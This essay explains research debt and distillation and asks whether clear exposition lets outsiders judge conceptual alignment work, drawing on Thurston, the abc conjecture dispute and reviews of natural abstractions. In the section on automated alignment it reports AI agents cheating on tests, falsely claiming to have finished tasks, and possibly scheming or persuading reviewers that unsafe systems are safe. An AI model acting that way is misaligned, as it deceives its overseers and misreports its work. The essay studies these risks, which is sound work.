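# Research debt and distillation: can explaining conceptual alignment work make it possible to judge?

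## What is research debt, and what does distillation do about it?

Research debt is the work of explaining and digesting ideas that a field has left undone, so that each newcomer has to do it again. Distillation reduces some of this debt by reworking an existing idea to make it easier to understand, often with a different form, notation or examples. (Machine learning has an unrelated technique of the same name, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.) The terms come from a 2017 essay about research in general. They were adopted by people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some of these people also hoped that an outsider could judge an idea once it was explained well.

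That hope matters most when outsiders have little but the text to go on. One example is an argument in *2018 Update* (2018), a strategy post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Natural selection favoured genes that got copied, but it produced humans who want things that merely went along with copying genes. Birth control now lets them satisfy those wants without copying their genes. Training an AI system is also a process of selection, in which an algorithm adjusts the system step by step towards a better score, so a system trained hard on one target may end up pursuing another. An experiment can show this happening in a particular system, but readers have to follow the argument to decide whether the comparison holds for systems far more capable than any yet built.

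Conceptual alignment work is supported mainly by argument, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle its claims. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith defines conceptual work by how others can check it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual work under this definition because physicists could check it with predictions and mathematics.

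Conceptual alignment work often produces a clearer way of thinking about a problem rather than a claim. MIRI calls this deconfusion, and aims for it so that people can discuss the problem "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Its example is infinity. A ten-year-old, or a leading mathematician of 1700, could get stuck asking what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. A student today has better concepts to start from and doesn't get stuck. MIRI conceded that outsiders would have to detect its progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations.

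A piece of work is evaluable when a competent outsider can identify its claims, judge whether the support for them holds, and judge whether the work matters. A reader can manage one of these and fail at the others. With the argument from evolution, the outsider would first have to settle whether its conclusion is that trained systems will acquire stray goals or only that they might. They would then have to judge whether the analogy holds, given that natural selection acted on genomes, which only indirectly shape what a brain learns, while training adjusts the system's own workings directly. Finally, they would have to judge whether a developer would do anything differently if the argument were sound.

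### The forms of the debt

In *Research Debt*, published in the online journal Distill, Olah and Carter (2017) borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where code written quickly makes later work harder. They compare a field to a mountain that each new researcher has to climb before adding a stone to the top. They think much of the climb is debt, because somebody could have built stairs, though people take its length as a sign of how much the field has achieved.

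Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt, and the forum LessWrong, where much conceptual alignment work appears, reproduces the list on its page about distillation. The plainest is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and readers have to struggle to understand it. Undigested ideas start out rough and stay rough because nobody has yet found the right analogy or vocabulary. Bad abstractions and notation persist because fields tend to keep the first formalism they develop. For example, an object with extra electrons has a negative charge, which has confused generations of students, and some mathematicians think twice pi would be a better constant for circles than pi. The fourth form is noise, meaning more papers than anyone can filter. Olah and Carter consider noise the main way experts feel the debt, since a badly explained paper takes real effort to summarize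 even in one sentence, and the profession rewards people for publishing a lot.

Noise has since become a larger problem in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call this pollution in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic that nonetheless draws a fair distinction between posting a result and having mathematicians vet and digest it. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use the term "verification debt" for a related backlog, the checking that somebody still has to do before others can rely on a claim. A proof can carry research debt without verification debt, since a computer check may leave no doubt that it is correct even though nobody has digested it.

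Celik and Al-Hashimi also point to a limit of the debt metaphor. No science establishes everything beyond doubt, and trying to would bring it to a halt, so the unchecked material that matters is whatever the next important decision depends on. The same seems true of explaining, since an idea that nobody uses can stay obscure without doing much harm.

Research debt is easy to overlook because everyone is used to it. According to Olah and Carter, readers see so many mediocre explanations that they assume explanations can't be better, and treat an excellent one as a miracle. Bad writing is only part of the problem. Some researchers have a far better version of an idea in their heads than any they have published, often because journals don't print that kind of thing.

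### What an explanation costs

Olah and Carter use the term "interpretive labour" for the effort needed to get an idea across, which they treat as divided between the writer and the reader. A writer can work on an explanation until readers absorb it easily, or can do the minimum and leave them to struggle. The division matters because a text usually has one writer and many readers. If the writer spends *a* hours and each of *N* readers spends *b* hours, the total is *a* + *bN*.

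In a made-up example, a researcher can write up an idea in 10 hours, and each reader needs 6 hours to follow it. A careful version would take 50 hours to write and 2 to read.

| Readers | Hasty version, 10 + 6*N* | Careful version, 50 + 2*N* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 hours | 60 hours |
| 10 | 70 hours | 70 hours |
| 50 | 310 hours | 150 hours |

The careful version takes 40 more hours to write and saves each reader 4 hours, so it breaks even at ten readers. Olah and Carter give an example with a much larger audience. Over 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second saves about 30 hours in total.

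The calculation gives the opposite result for a small subfield. A line of research with half a dozen followers falls below the break-even point, so writing in shorthand wastes no time overall. But *N* is not fixed. It includes everyone who will read the text in later years, and it depends on *b*, since an outsider who would spend two hours on an idea may not spend six. If a text has only five readers because it takes six hours to read, the formula for the careful version should use a number higher than five.

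Even with a large audience, the writer loses time and the readers save it. With fifty readers, the writer gives up 40 hours and the readers save 200 in total. Someone else can distill the hasty text later, but that takes longer. The distiller spends 6 hours reading it and 50 writing, and so needs more than fourteen further readers for the work to save time overall. People who have already struggled through the hasty text save no time.

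Olah and Carter apply the same formula to a group whose members all try to follow one another. Each person writes once and reads everybody else, which takes *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) hours. If each member has 200 hours a year for this, the group can have up to 32 members with the hasty style and 76 with the careful style. Beyond that size, people can't keep up with everyone, so they narrow their interests and the field fragments.

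All of this measures the time until a reader understands. It assumes that readers of both versions reach the same understanding, and it doesn't measure whether they judge the idea correctly. The formula gives the same result whether a writer cuts *b* from six hours to two by finding a better notation or by leaving out the awkward step in the argument.

### Changing the idea

Olah and Carter argue that distillation is more than polish, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, and refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. A well-known example from physics, which MIRI also uses, is James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism. Michael Faraday had recorded his intuitions in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. Working from them, Maxwell invented a formal language that expressed the same content in three lines. It is hard to separate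 his explanation of Faraday's ideas from the new physics he contributed.

A distillation may contain a discovery, but it doesn't have to. Smaller changes, such as a new name, can help a good deal too. Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) mentions the word "manifold", which replaced a long description involving local coordinates and ten determinants, at least one of which must not be zero. He writes that such names may or may not have advanced the experts' own insight, but they made insights much easier to pass on.

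If explaining takes research-level understanding, a field cannot leave it to less skilled writers, and one textbook author cannot do it for a whole subject. Olah and Carter therefore want the distiller to be a recognised role, like the theorist or the experimentalist. In 2017 they saw almost no one filling it. They grant that this is partly because some researchers want their work to look difficult, but they put more weight on the time explaining takes away from getting results and the lack of a career for people who want to do it. Exposition has also long been held in low esteem, at least in mathematics. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who called it "work for second-rate minds".

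### How a field emptied

William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, began his career working on foliations. A foliation fills a space with layers, like a fabric made of infinitely thin stripes. The field was busy in the early 1970s. Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems in it, wrote up the most important in what he calls respectable papers, and fell behind on writing up the rest. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was leaving little for others to prove. Graduate students stopped taking it up. By 1994, he thought, few people understood the subject nearly as well as mathematicians had at its height.

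He denies that the questions had run out and gives two other causes. One is that his papers were hard to follow. They relied on background that the young subject had not standardised, and contained cryptic remarks that mystified most readers, such as that a certain invariant "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". The other is that mathematicians want to understand things for themselves and also need credit for theorems of their own, and he had left them little opportunity for either.

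*W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics* (Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, 2019) gives a slightly different account from France, then the world centre of the subject. It reports that Thurston solved all the major open problems within four or five years, and that this eventually led to the disappearance of the foliations group at Orsay, near Paris. This suggests that people left more because the major problems had been solved than because they could not understand the papers. Yet it also reports that Thurston's 1976 paper, which supposedly killed the field, called for further work, especially by geometrical methods, because his own made the foliations hard to picture. It also describes recent results on problems from that period, which support his view that much remained to be done. It leaves open how many people left because of the writing and how many because the famous problems had been solved.

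Thurston compares this with his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, where he tried to avoid repeating what had happened. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and tried to show in them how he really thought. He explained concepts first and was slow to state or publish all the theorems he could prove. Other people found their own proofs, and the subject thrived. But this doesn't isolate the effect of exposition, because he claimed less as well as explaining more. A story from Bessis suggests that claiming less can matter a good deal. He announced a theorem at the bottom of a conference slide, never wrote it up, and later realised that by claiming it he had removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

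Thurston may also be a biased source. Hanna and Larvor point out in *As Thurston Says* that he was defending his professional conduct. Two colleagues, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, had in effect accused him of taking credit for theorems he had only sketched, and he answered with an essay on the importance of shared understanding. His account of foliations is more credible because he is candid about his own part in the decline, but it is still one man's explanation of one case. It makes research debt a likely contributor to the collapse but doesn't show that it was the main one.

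### Learning, building and judging

A good explanation may help people learn an idea, build on it, and judge it. Advocates of distillation tend not to separate these benefits, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. For conceptual alignment work, the benefit in doubt is helping people judge ideas.

Foliations illustrate the first two. People left the field because they could not easily learn the material or saw nothing for themselves to add, not because the theorems looked wrong. The later episode shows building without judging. When Thurston proved a large part of his main conjecture about three-dimensional spaces, mathematicians very quickly began to quote and use the result. They relied on the existing documentation, their belief in him and the opinions of experts he had talked to. Few worked through the harder sections of his notes until much later. Learning without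 judging is even more common. A student can learn the argument from evolution and birth control in five minutes and repeat it accurately without knowing whether the analogy is any good.

Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematical Understanding* that philosophers of mathematics have mostly studied what justifies a claim to knowledge, whereas mathematicians also want to understand. Distillation aims at understanding, so it helps people judge work to the extent that understanding a claim helps them tell whether it is justified.

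There are reasons to think it helps. In Thurston's experience, mathematicians are not very good at checking a proof's formal correctness but are quite good at sensing where it might be weak, and he wanted proofs to be as clear and simple as possible so that weaknesses would be easy to detect. Hanna and Larvor reconstruct a stronger version of his argument, in which one person creates a whole new body of mathematics and the community has to learn it before anybody is competent to review it. They compare this to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. When they wrote, most of the few people who understood his theory were his students or associates, and mathematicians at large could not agree on whether the proof was reliable. Hanna and Larvor add that the argument applies only in this rare situation. An alignment research programme with its own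 vocabulary and a handful of adherents seems to be in a similar position.

More direct evidence comes from a trial of AI systems on research mathematics. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten research-level questions under the name First Proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whose assessment Bessis reports, counted between six and eight of them as solved across all attempts. He found many of the correct solutions so poorly written that they were exceedingly difficult to check, and often he could not make out the main idea. Since the reasoning was sound and the readers were experts, the difficulty was largely due to the exposition. The trial clearly shows that bad explanation can obstruct judgement, but it does not show that good explanation is enough to make judgement accurate.

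Mathematicians can also find out by having a computer check a formal version of the proof, which settles whether the conclusion follows from the statement as encoded. As Celik and Al-Hashimi note, people must still decide whether that statement captures the intended problem and what the result contributes. In the terms used above, the computer check settles whether the support holds, and human readers must do the other two parts of the evaluation. In conceptual alignment work, they must do all three. When a clear account of such work persuades someone, no proof checker can show afterwards whether the clarity helped them see how the argument works or only made it easier to accept.

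## Why is conceptual alignment work hard to judge?

Bad explanation makes conceptual alignment work hard to judge, but perfect explanations would not remove all of the difficulty. For example, readers given a perfect explanation of the argument from evolution and birth control would still have to decide how much they can infer from it about AI systems that nobody has built.

### What experiments and proofs leave over

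In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Automating a job is much easier when people can tell good work from bad, so he sorts research by how people check it.

Work with a numerical target is the easiest to check. A developer can measure how well a model predicts internet text, and an alignment researcher can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks. What Carlsmith calls normal science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth running and whether the results fit the proposed explanation. He thinks people have a good record of answering these because they keep correcting their ideas through experiments and are fairly good at telling whether mathematics is right, even without a computer's help. Much alignment research is normal science. For example, one team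 found that training language models to write insecure code made them misbehave much more widely, and anyone who doubts the team's interpretation can run another experiment.

The remaining category, conceptual research, covers questions that people can think and argue about but whose answers they don't get to see afterwards. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Within alignment, he includes early arguments for worrying about the problem, attempts to define agency, and overall strategies. He also includes at least part of any safety case, which is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to use. Making that argument requires somebody to combine many findings into one estimate of risk.

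Carlsmith counts work as conceptual when no useful test is available before people need to judge it. This includes forecasts, which have a true answer that comes too late to help. The same argument could be conceptual one year and testable a few years later. For example, as models improved, researchers became able to test ideas about deceptive AI that had once been purely theoretical.

Carlsmith considers the human record of judging conceptual research pretty weak, because disagreements last much longer in philosophy or politics than in the empirical sciences. He grants that philosophers often agree about which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers. Agreement about quality helps someone who only wants AI systems to match the best human work, but an outsider deciding whether to act on a claim needs to know whether it is true. Alignment researchers don't even agree about which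 existing work is good. Poor exposition seems unlikely to explain all of this, since analytic philosophers work hard to state their arguments clearly and still disagree.

Readers can also judge a text by where it came from. Someone unsure about a string theory textbook can work through its claims, or look at its authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed it. Most people do some of both, as mathematicians did when they used Thurston's theorem before working through his notes. Distillation makes the claims easier to work through, but that may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess new string theory research, even if somebody divided the job into small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points for them.

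One commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10, for how quickly the body reabsorbs neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both. The commenter thought that the lower figure measured how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that the experimenters had mistaken this for reabsorption. A scientist who trusted only measurements might never have considered this possibility, and might have concluded that biology is messy. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to contain similar mistakes.

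Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking. But his category depends on how people can check a claim, and once somebody suggests that an experiment measured the wrong thing, other experiments can test the suggestion. The commenter replied that this doesn't help with ideas nobody has suggested. A reader can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something, but not a claim that nothing is missing.

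Carlsmith answered that other fields face much the same problem. This is a reasonable reply to his question of whether alignment research is harder to automate than other research, but it is less reassuring for someone reading a distillation. A clear account makes the stated steps easy to inspect and may make a missing step easier to notice. Still, a reader who finds no gap can't conclude that there isn't one.

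### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute worry about errors that survive careful checking. They argue that AI research agents could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even assuming the agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can say precisely what makes something look like a bus, but people are very good at it. The difficult tasks are what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly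 carried light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century, and gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists understood the idea and believed it, so obscure writing doesn't seem to have been the problem, and a clearer explanation might only have convinced more people.

Physicists corrected the mistake because later work exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because they might discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after a dangerous system has been released.

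They single out two tasks as particularly important. One is deciding what a measurement implies about alignment. Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much they can learn from these. The other is combining evidence. Ten papers may each give some reason to think that a system is safe, but if they share an assumption, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

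A made-up calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that a system is or isn't scheming, and each of ten findings is twice as likely if it isn't. If the findings are independent, each one doubles the odds against scheming, so all ten raise them to 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption about how models work, and are no evidence either way if it is false. If the reader, after seeing the findings, still gives the assumption a 10% chance of being false, the probability of scheming is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. That is roughly fifty times higher, even though each paper may have reported its results correctly. A distiller could help by pointing out the shared assumption, but would have to notice it first.

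Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents can also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training tend to share biases. They can also produce more work than people have time to review properly, and eventually they may use arguments that people can't follow.

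The paper has more evidence that agents make errors than that those errors go unnoticed. It cites figures from spring 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. But evaluators caught these cases, and the ones they miss are hard to count. The claim that many important errors will escape notice rests mostly on argument, so it is also conceptual alignment work.

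One of the paper's proposals is close to distillation. An agent would periodically turn a large body of research into a few new pieces of work that people could check more easily. Bowkis and colleagues call the result a compactification, and they would score it by how well a second agent could use it to predict the original papers' conclusions. A compactification could therefore score well even if those conclusions were wrong, for example because the papers shared a false assumption.

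### A proof in dispute since 2012

Mathematics has an agreed test of correctness, so it can show how much trouble exposition causes on its own. The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *d* is bigger than *c*. In 4 + 9 = 13, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 13, so *d* is 78. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is only 30. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare. More precisely, for any ε above zero, only finitely many of these triples have *c* greater than *d* raised to the power 1 + ε.

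In August 2012 Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture using inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed himself. Three months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that Mochizuki was responsible for convincing them. She wrote that it would be nice of them to try to understand his work, but they had no duty to. In other words, she thought most of the interpretive labour should fall on him.

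The dispute came to centre on one step in the third of Mochizuki's papers, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Two mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto in 2018 to discuss it with him, and reported that he couldn't give a convincing argument for it. Mochizuki replied that the argument they were criticising wasn't his. His own institute's journal later published the papers.

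A Japanese group, Project LANA, is now trying to have a computer check the theory. It plans to write the argument in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Before the computer can check the disputed step, somebody has to understand it well enough to write it in Lean.

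LANA had not reached that point by July 2026, nearly three years after preparations began. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many of the project's members still could not see how the corollary follows. Mochizuki's papers don't clearly explain why two of the calculations are "tautologically equivalent". The project suspended judgement because its members couldn't tell whether the proof has a gap or they haven't understood the theory deeply enough.

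This work did make the disagreement more precise. Scholze and Stix had objected that some of the quantities in the argument don't match up, and that correcting for this would make the result too weak to prove the conjecture. LANA agrees that this would be fatal to the argument Scholze and Stix describe, but thinks Mochizuki intends a different one. His version depends on a condition that LANA considers "not manifestly false" but can't prove.

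Observers draw different conclusions. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, offers what he calls a non-expert opinion that LANA found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had pointed, and that the journal's refereeing failed. He adds that Scholze and Stix never claimed to have shown that nobody could repair the gap. nLab, a mathematics wiki, goes further and states that they showed the proof to be incorrect. Mochizuki stands by the proof. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he treats Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it, but his code for the disputed step is only a skeleton.

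The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how useful a good exposition can be. An internal Anthropic model completed the proof in Lean in September 2026. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the model followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of the original proof. The comparison with abc isn't perfect, because mathematicians had long accepted Fermat's Last Theorem, but the model had a usable account of the whole argument, while LANA still lacks one for the disputed step.

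Even so, mathematicians have a rule that an argument doesn't count as a proof until someone can justify every necessary step, whether the fault lies with the author or the readers. Some mathematical errors also leave little to argue about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions three retractions among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, all because of a sign error and none in a paper that came with Lean code. Conceptual alignment work has no equivalent rule. If a critic finds a weakness in the comparison between evolution and training, readers may become less confident in the conclusion, but they can reasonably disagree about how much less.

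### A funder asks outside experts

Funders have to make decisions about conceptual work before such disagreements end. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, considered funding MIRI. At the time MIRI worked mainly on what it called agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers to assess this research and commissioned outside academics to review three recent papers. It later published the reviews without the reviewers' names.

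In its public account of the grant, Open Philanthropy described MIRI's progress as limited, and compared the work under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought the research had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other work it could fund. It gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because it was unsure of its assessment and partly because it valued MIRI's other contributions to the field.

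These papers contained theorems, so the reviewers could check much of the support for their claims by checking proofs. But a correct theorem about ideal reasoners may not help anyone build a safe AI system. To judge whether the work mattered, the reviewers had to rely on arguments about what future systems would be like and what their designers would need to know.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years. One reason was that a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding had written a very positive review of a paper on logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it was more confident than before that the work had a real chance of being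 extremely valuable. It had also funded more alignment research elsewhere by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others.

The change was reasonable, since the new paper gave Open Philanthropy more evidence. But a single review made a strikingly large difference after such a careful assessment. Open Philanthropy's advisers knew the field, so a lack of background probably doesn't explain why they remained unconvinced. They seem to have disagreed with MIRI about what was important.

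### Which causes can distillation remove?

Distillation helps most when readers can't reconstruct a claim. LANA's members don't know why Corollary 3.12 is supposed to follow. A better account would help by either giving them the reason or making it clear that Mochizuki doesn't have one. Distillation would also help with an alignment argument whose author never says whether a conclusion is certain or merely possible.

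Distillation can also supply missing background, though the effort this takes varies enormously. A page is enough to explain natural selection to someone who wants to follow the argument from evolution, but after years of work LANA still isn't sure that it understands IUT. If readers need that much background, a distillation may help specialists in neighbouring fields and still leave most outsiders relying on someone else's opinion.

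A distiller can't supply ground truth where none is available, but researchers could create partial substitutes. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and testing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer reliably and non-experts can't. Researchers could also use either method to test distillation, by giving one group the original text and another a distilled version and seeing which group judges the work more accurately. But the planted mistakes would be ones that somebody already knew how to recognise, and neither method would reveal errors that the experts share.

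Distillation also cannot give people a shared way to judge importance. It can show them what they disagree about, such as whether future AI systems will resemble ideal reasoners, which may help them decide what evidence to look for. It may also reveal that people who seemed to agree had understood the claim differently. Expert ratings, including those of Carlsmith's separate report on power-seeking AI, provide some evidence of how far readers agree once an argument is clear.

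Nobody has measured how much of the difficulty comes from each cause. Even estimating it would require some distillation, because two people who disagree about an unclear argument may have different claims in mind.

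## What have synthesis posts revealed about the work they summarise?

A synthesis post is a long article that gathers a scattered body of work, restates its claims and usually assesses them. Its writer has to work out each idea from the text, and so may notice faults that the original author missed. Authors can miss faults even when they write an idea out, because they already know what they mean.

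By 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth had spent more than three years developing a theory of natural abstractions in a long series of forum posts. Most of the definitions and proofs were informal, so readers could easily confuse what he had proved with what he suspected. That year Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a review that restated the whole theory, supplied some missing proofs and criticised the rest. They checked their understanding with Wentworth in person and showed him a draft.

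An abstraction, in this theory, is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. For example, someone can describe how fast a gear turns without tracking its atoms. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world allows many good summaries like this, and that very different minds will settle on roughly the same ones. If AI systems share human concepts, developers have a better chance of understanding what goes on inside them and directing them towards things people care about. Wentworth argues that minds converge because natural abstractions consist of information repeated in many places. Someone could work out the gear's speed from any small patch of it, but not the velocity of a single atom on the far side.

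### Nine claims instead of one

Wentworth usually divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into three parts. The reviewers found nine claims in it, some of which his posts rarely mentioned. One is that most minds use the same small set of abstractions. Another is that these abstractions are distinct, such as a gear's speed and its temperature, rather than endless blends of the two. A third is that any sufficiently general mind can learn all of them.

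The distinctions matter because the reassuring conclusion depends on all three. Humans and AI systems could draw on the same stock of concepts but learn different parts of it, and an AI system might then think in terms that people have never used. If the concepts blended continuously into one another, a researcher looking inside an AI system for the concept of temperature might find only something close to it.

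Once the claims were separate, readers could criticise them one at a time. One commenter objected to the word "most", since a defender could dismiss any mind with different concepts as an exception. Another tested the claim about repeated information on the number three. The commenter had a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, but nobody could tell from any one of them that there were three things. Both objections are about whether the hypothesis means anything definite, and neither requires any of the mathematics.

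### What the theorems prove

The reviewers also worked out which claims had proofs. Wentworth had given detailed sketches for two theorems, and the reviewers stated both precisely and proved them in full. For his account of natural abstractions as repeated information, they found only rough sketches and intuitive arguments.

One of the two, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on are parts of the world, and each affects later ones only through the next in line. The information Mₙ carries about M₁ can't rise as *n* grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Far enough down the line, each part passes on nearly everything it still carries about M₁. In Wentworth's terms, a summary fₙ(Mₙ) stops changing in the limit.

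He had also cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary", meaning one that a few numbers can express. The reviewers replaced fₙ with its definition, P(M₁ | Mₙ), which is the probability that someone who knows Mₙ should give to each possible state of M₁. The theorem doesn't require this summary to be low-dimensional. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the whole message survives, however long it is, and the theorem still holds.

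Wentworth replied that he had been a bit overexcited and had made too strong a claim. His experience of physics had led him to assume that such summaries would be low-dimensional, and he now thought this was arguably false in general. Criticism of conceptual work is rarely resolved this clearly, but here the dispute was about one sentence, and a simple example showed that the theorem didn't support it. The reviewers agreed with him that the real world has small summaries at large distances, but they believed it because of everyday examples and thought the theorem added little.

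The other theorem, a generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, describes the form that a probability distribution must take when a few numbers can summarise a large body of data. In 2022 Wentworth mentioned a proof that would connect it to natural abstractions. He later told the reviewers privately that this proof was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false. The review reported both points, which someone relying on his earlier plan would not have known.

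### Which gaps closed?

Wentworth had described the core theory as 80% "nailed down". The reviewers disagreed and listed gaps specific enough that anyone could later check whether he had filled them.

One objection was that the theorems concerned infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to somebody a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy. A theory of what survives at infinite distance would therefore leave out most of the abstractions people use. Wentworth agreed, and later conceded that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

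He has since made clear progress on it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is natural if it accounts for everything that separate observations have in common and each observation is enough to reveal it. The temperature of a gas comes close, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one chunk by examining another. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent that accounts for what Bob's observations have in common, and that no other kind of latent gives her this guarantee.

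The theorems need only two observations, and they still work when the conditions hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The second batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair guess. But natural latents don't always exist. *Natural Latents* shows that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from each observation separately and the observations are otherwise independent.

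The reviewers also objected that the theory depends on how someone divides up the world. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line as each other, their positions contain repeated information, because each reveals something about the other. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the repetition. Wentworth replied that physics gives a reason to divide the world into local patches. A physicist commenting on the review said that researchers in quantum mechanics rely on locality to solve a similar problem. One reviewer remained doubtful because the centre of mass seemed a perfectly reasonable thing to describe. The 2025 paper explicitly assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up what they observe, but it doesn't establish whether a human and an AI system would agree.

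A third gap was about how minds store abstractions. The theorems measured only information, but two minds could hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. For example, a text can be mathematically scrambled in a way that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse, so that it still contains all the original information but nobody can read it. Wentworth agreed with this too, and said it was the main thing he had been working on. Nearly three years later, in *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) still listed it among the main obstacles. He described natural latents as a major foothold, but said he had shifted his attention to finding the next one.

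The reviewers worried that Wentworth had published no major experiments on a hypothesis he considered mostly empirical. He answered that he ran experiments when he could learn something from them, and wasn't yet trying to produce evidence to convince other people. At the end of 2025 he described the study of how trained networks represent the world as wide open. One reader of *The Plan* thought he was repeating an old mistake by trying to reach a general theory from a few examples. The reader thought natural latents lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree.

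Wentworth said that he was already working on finite cases, and on representation, before the review appeared, so the review shouldn't be credited with the progress on finite cases. His critics were partly attacking a position he had begun to leave, but other readers couldn't have known this because he hadn't published the newer work.

### A flaw that careful reading missed

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on a proof connecting two kinds of natural latent, which they published in August 2025. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrated the two kinds with a room whose temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether somebody gets goose pimples. The temperature explains why the fog and the goose pimples go together, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either, so it is a stochastic natural latent.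 If the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperature, you can tell from either one whether the room is above or below that point, and this cruder variable is a deterministic natural latent.

The theorem is that if a good stochastic latent exists, so does a reasonably good deterministic one. To state it exactly, let I(A;B|C) be how much A reveals about B to someone who already knows C, and let H(A|B) be how uncertain someone who knows B remains about A. For observations X and Y and a latent Λ, the errors are:

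- stochastic: I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)
- deterministic: I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y)

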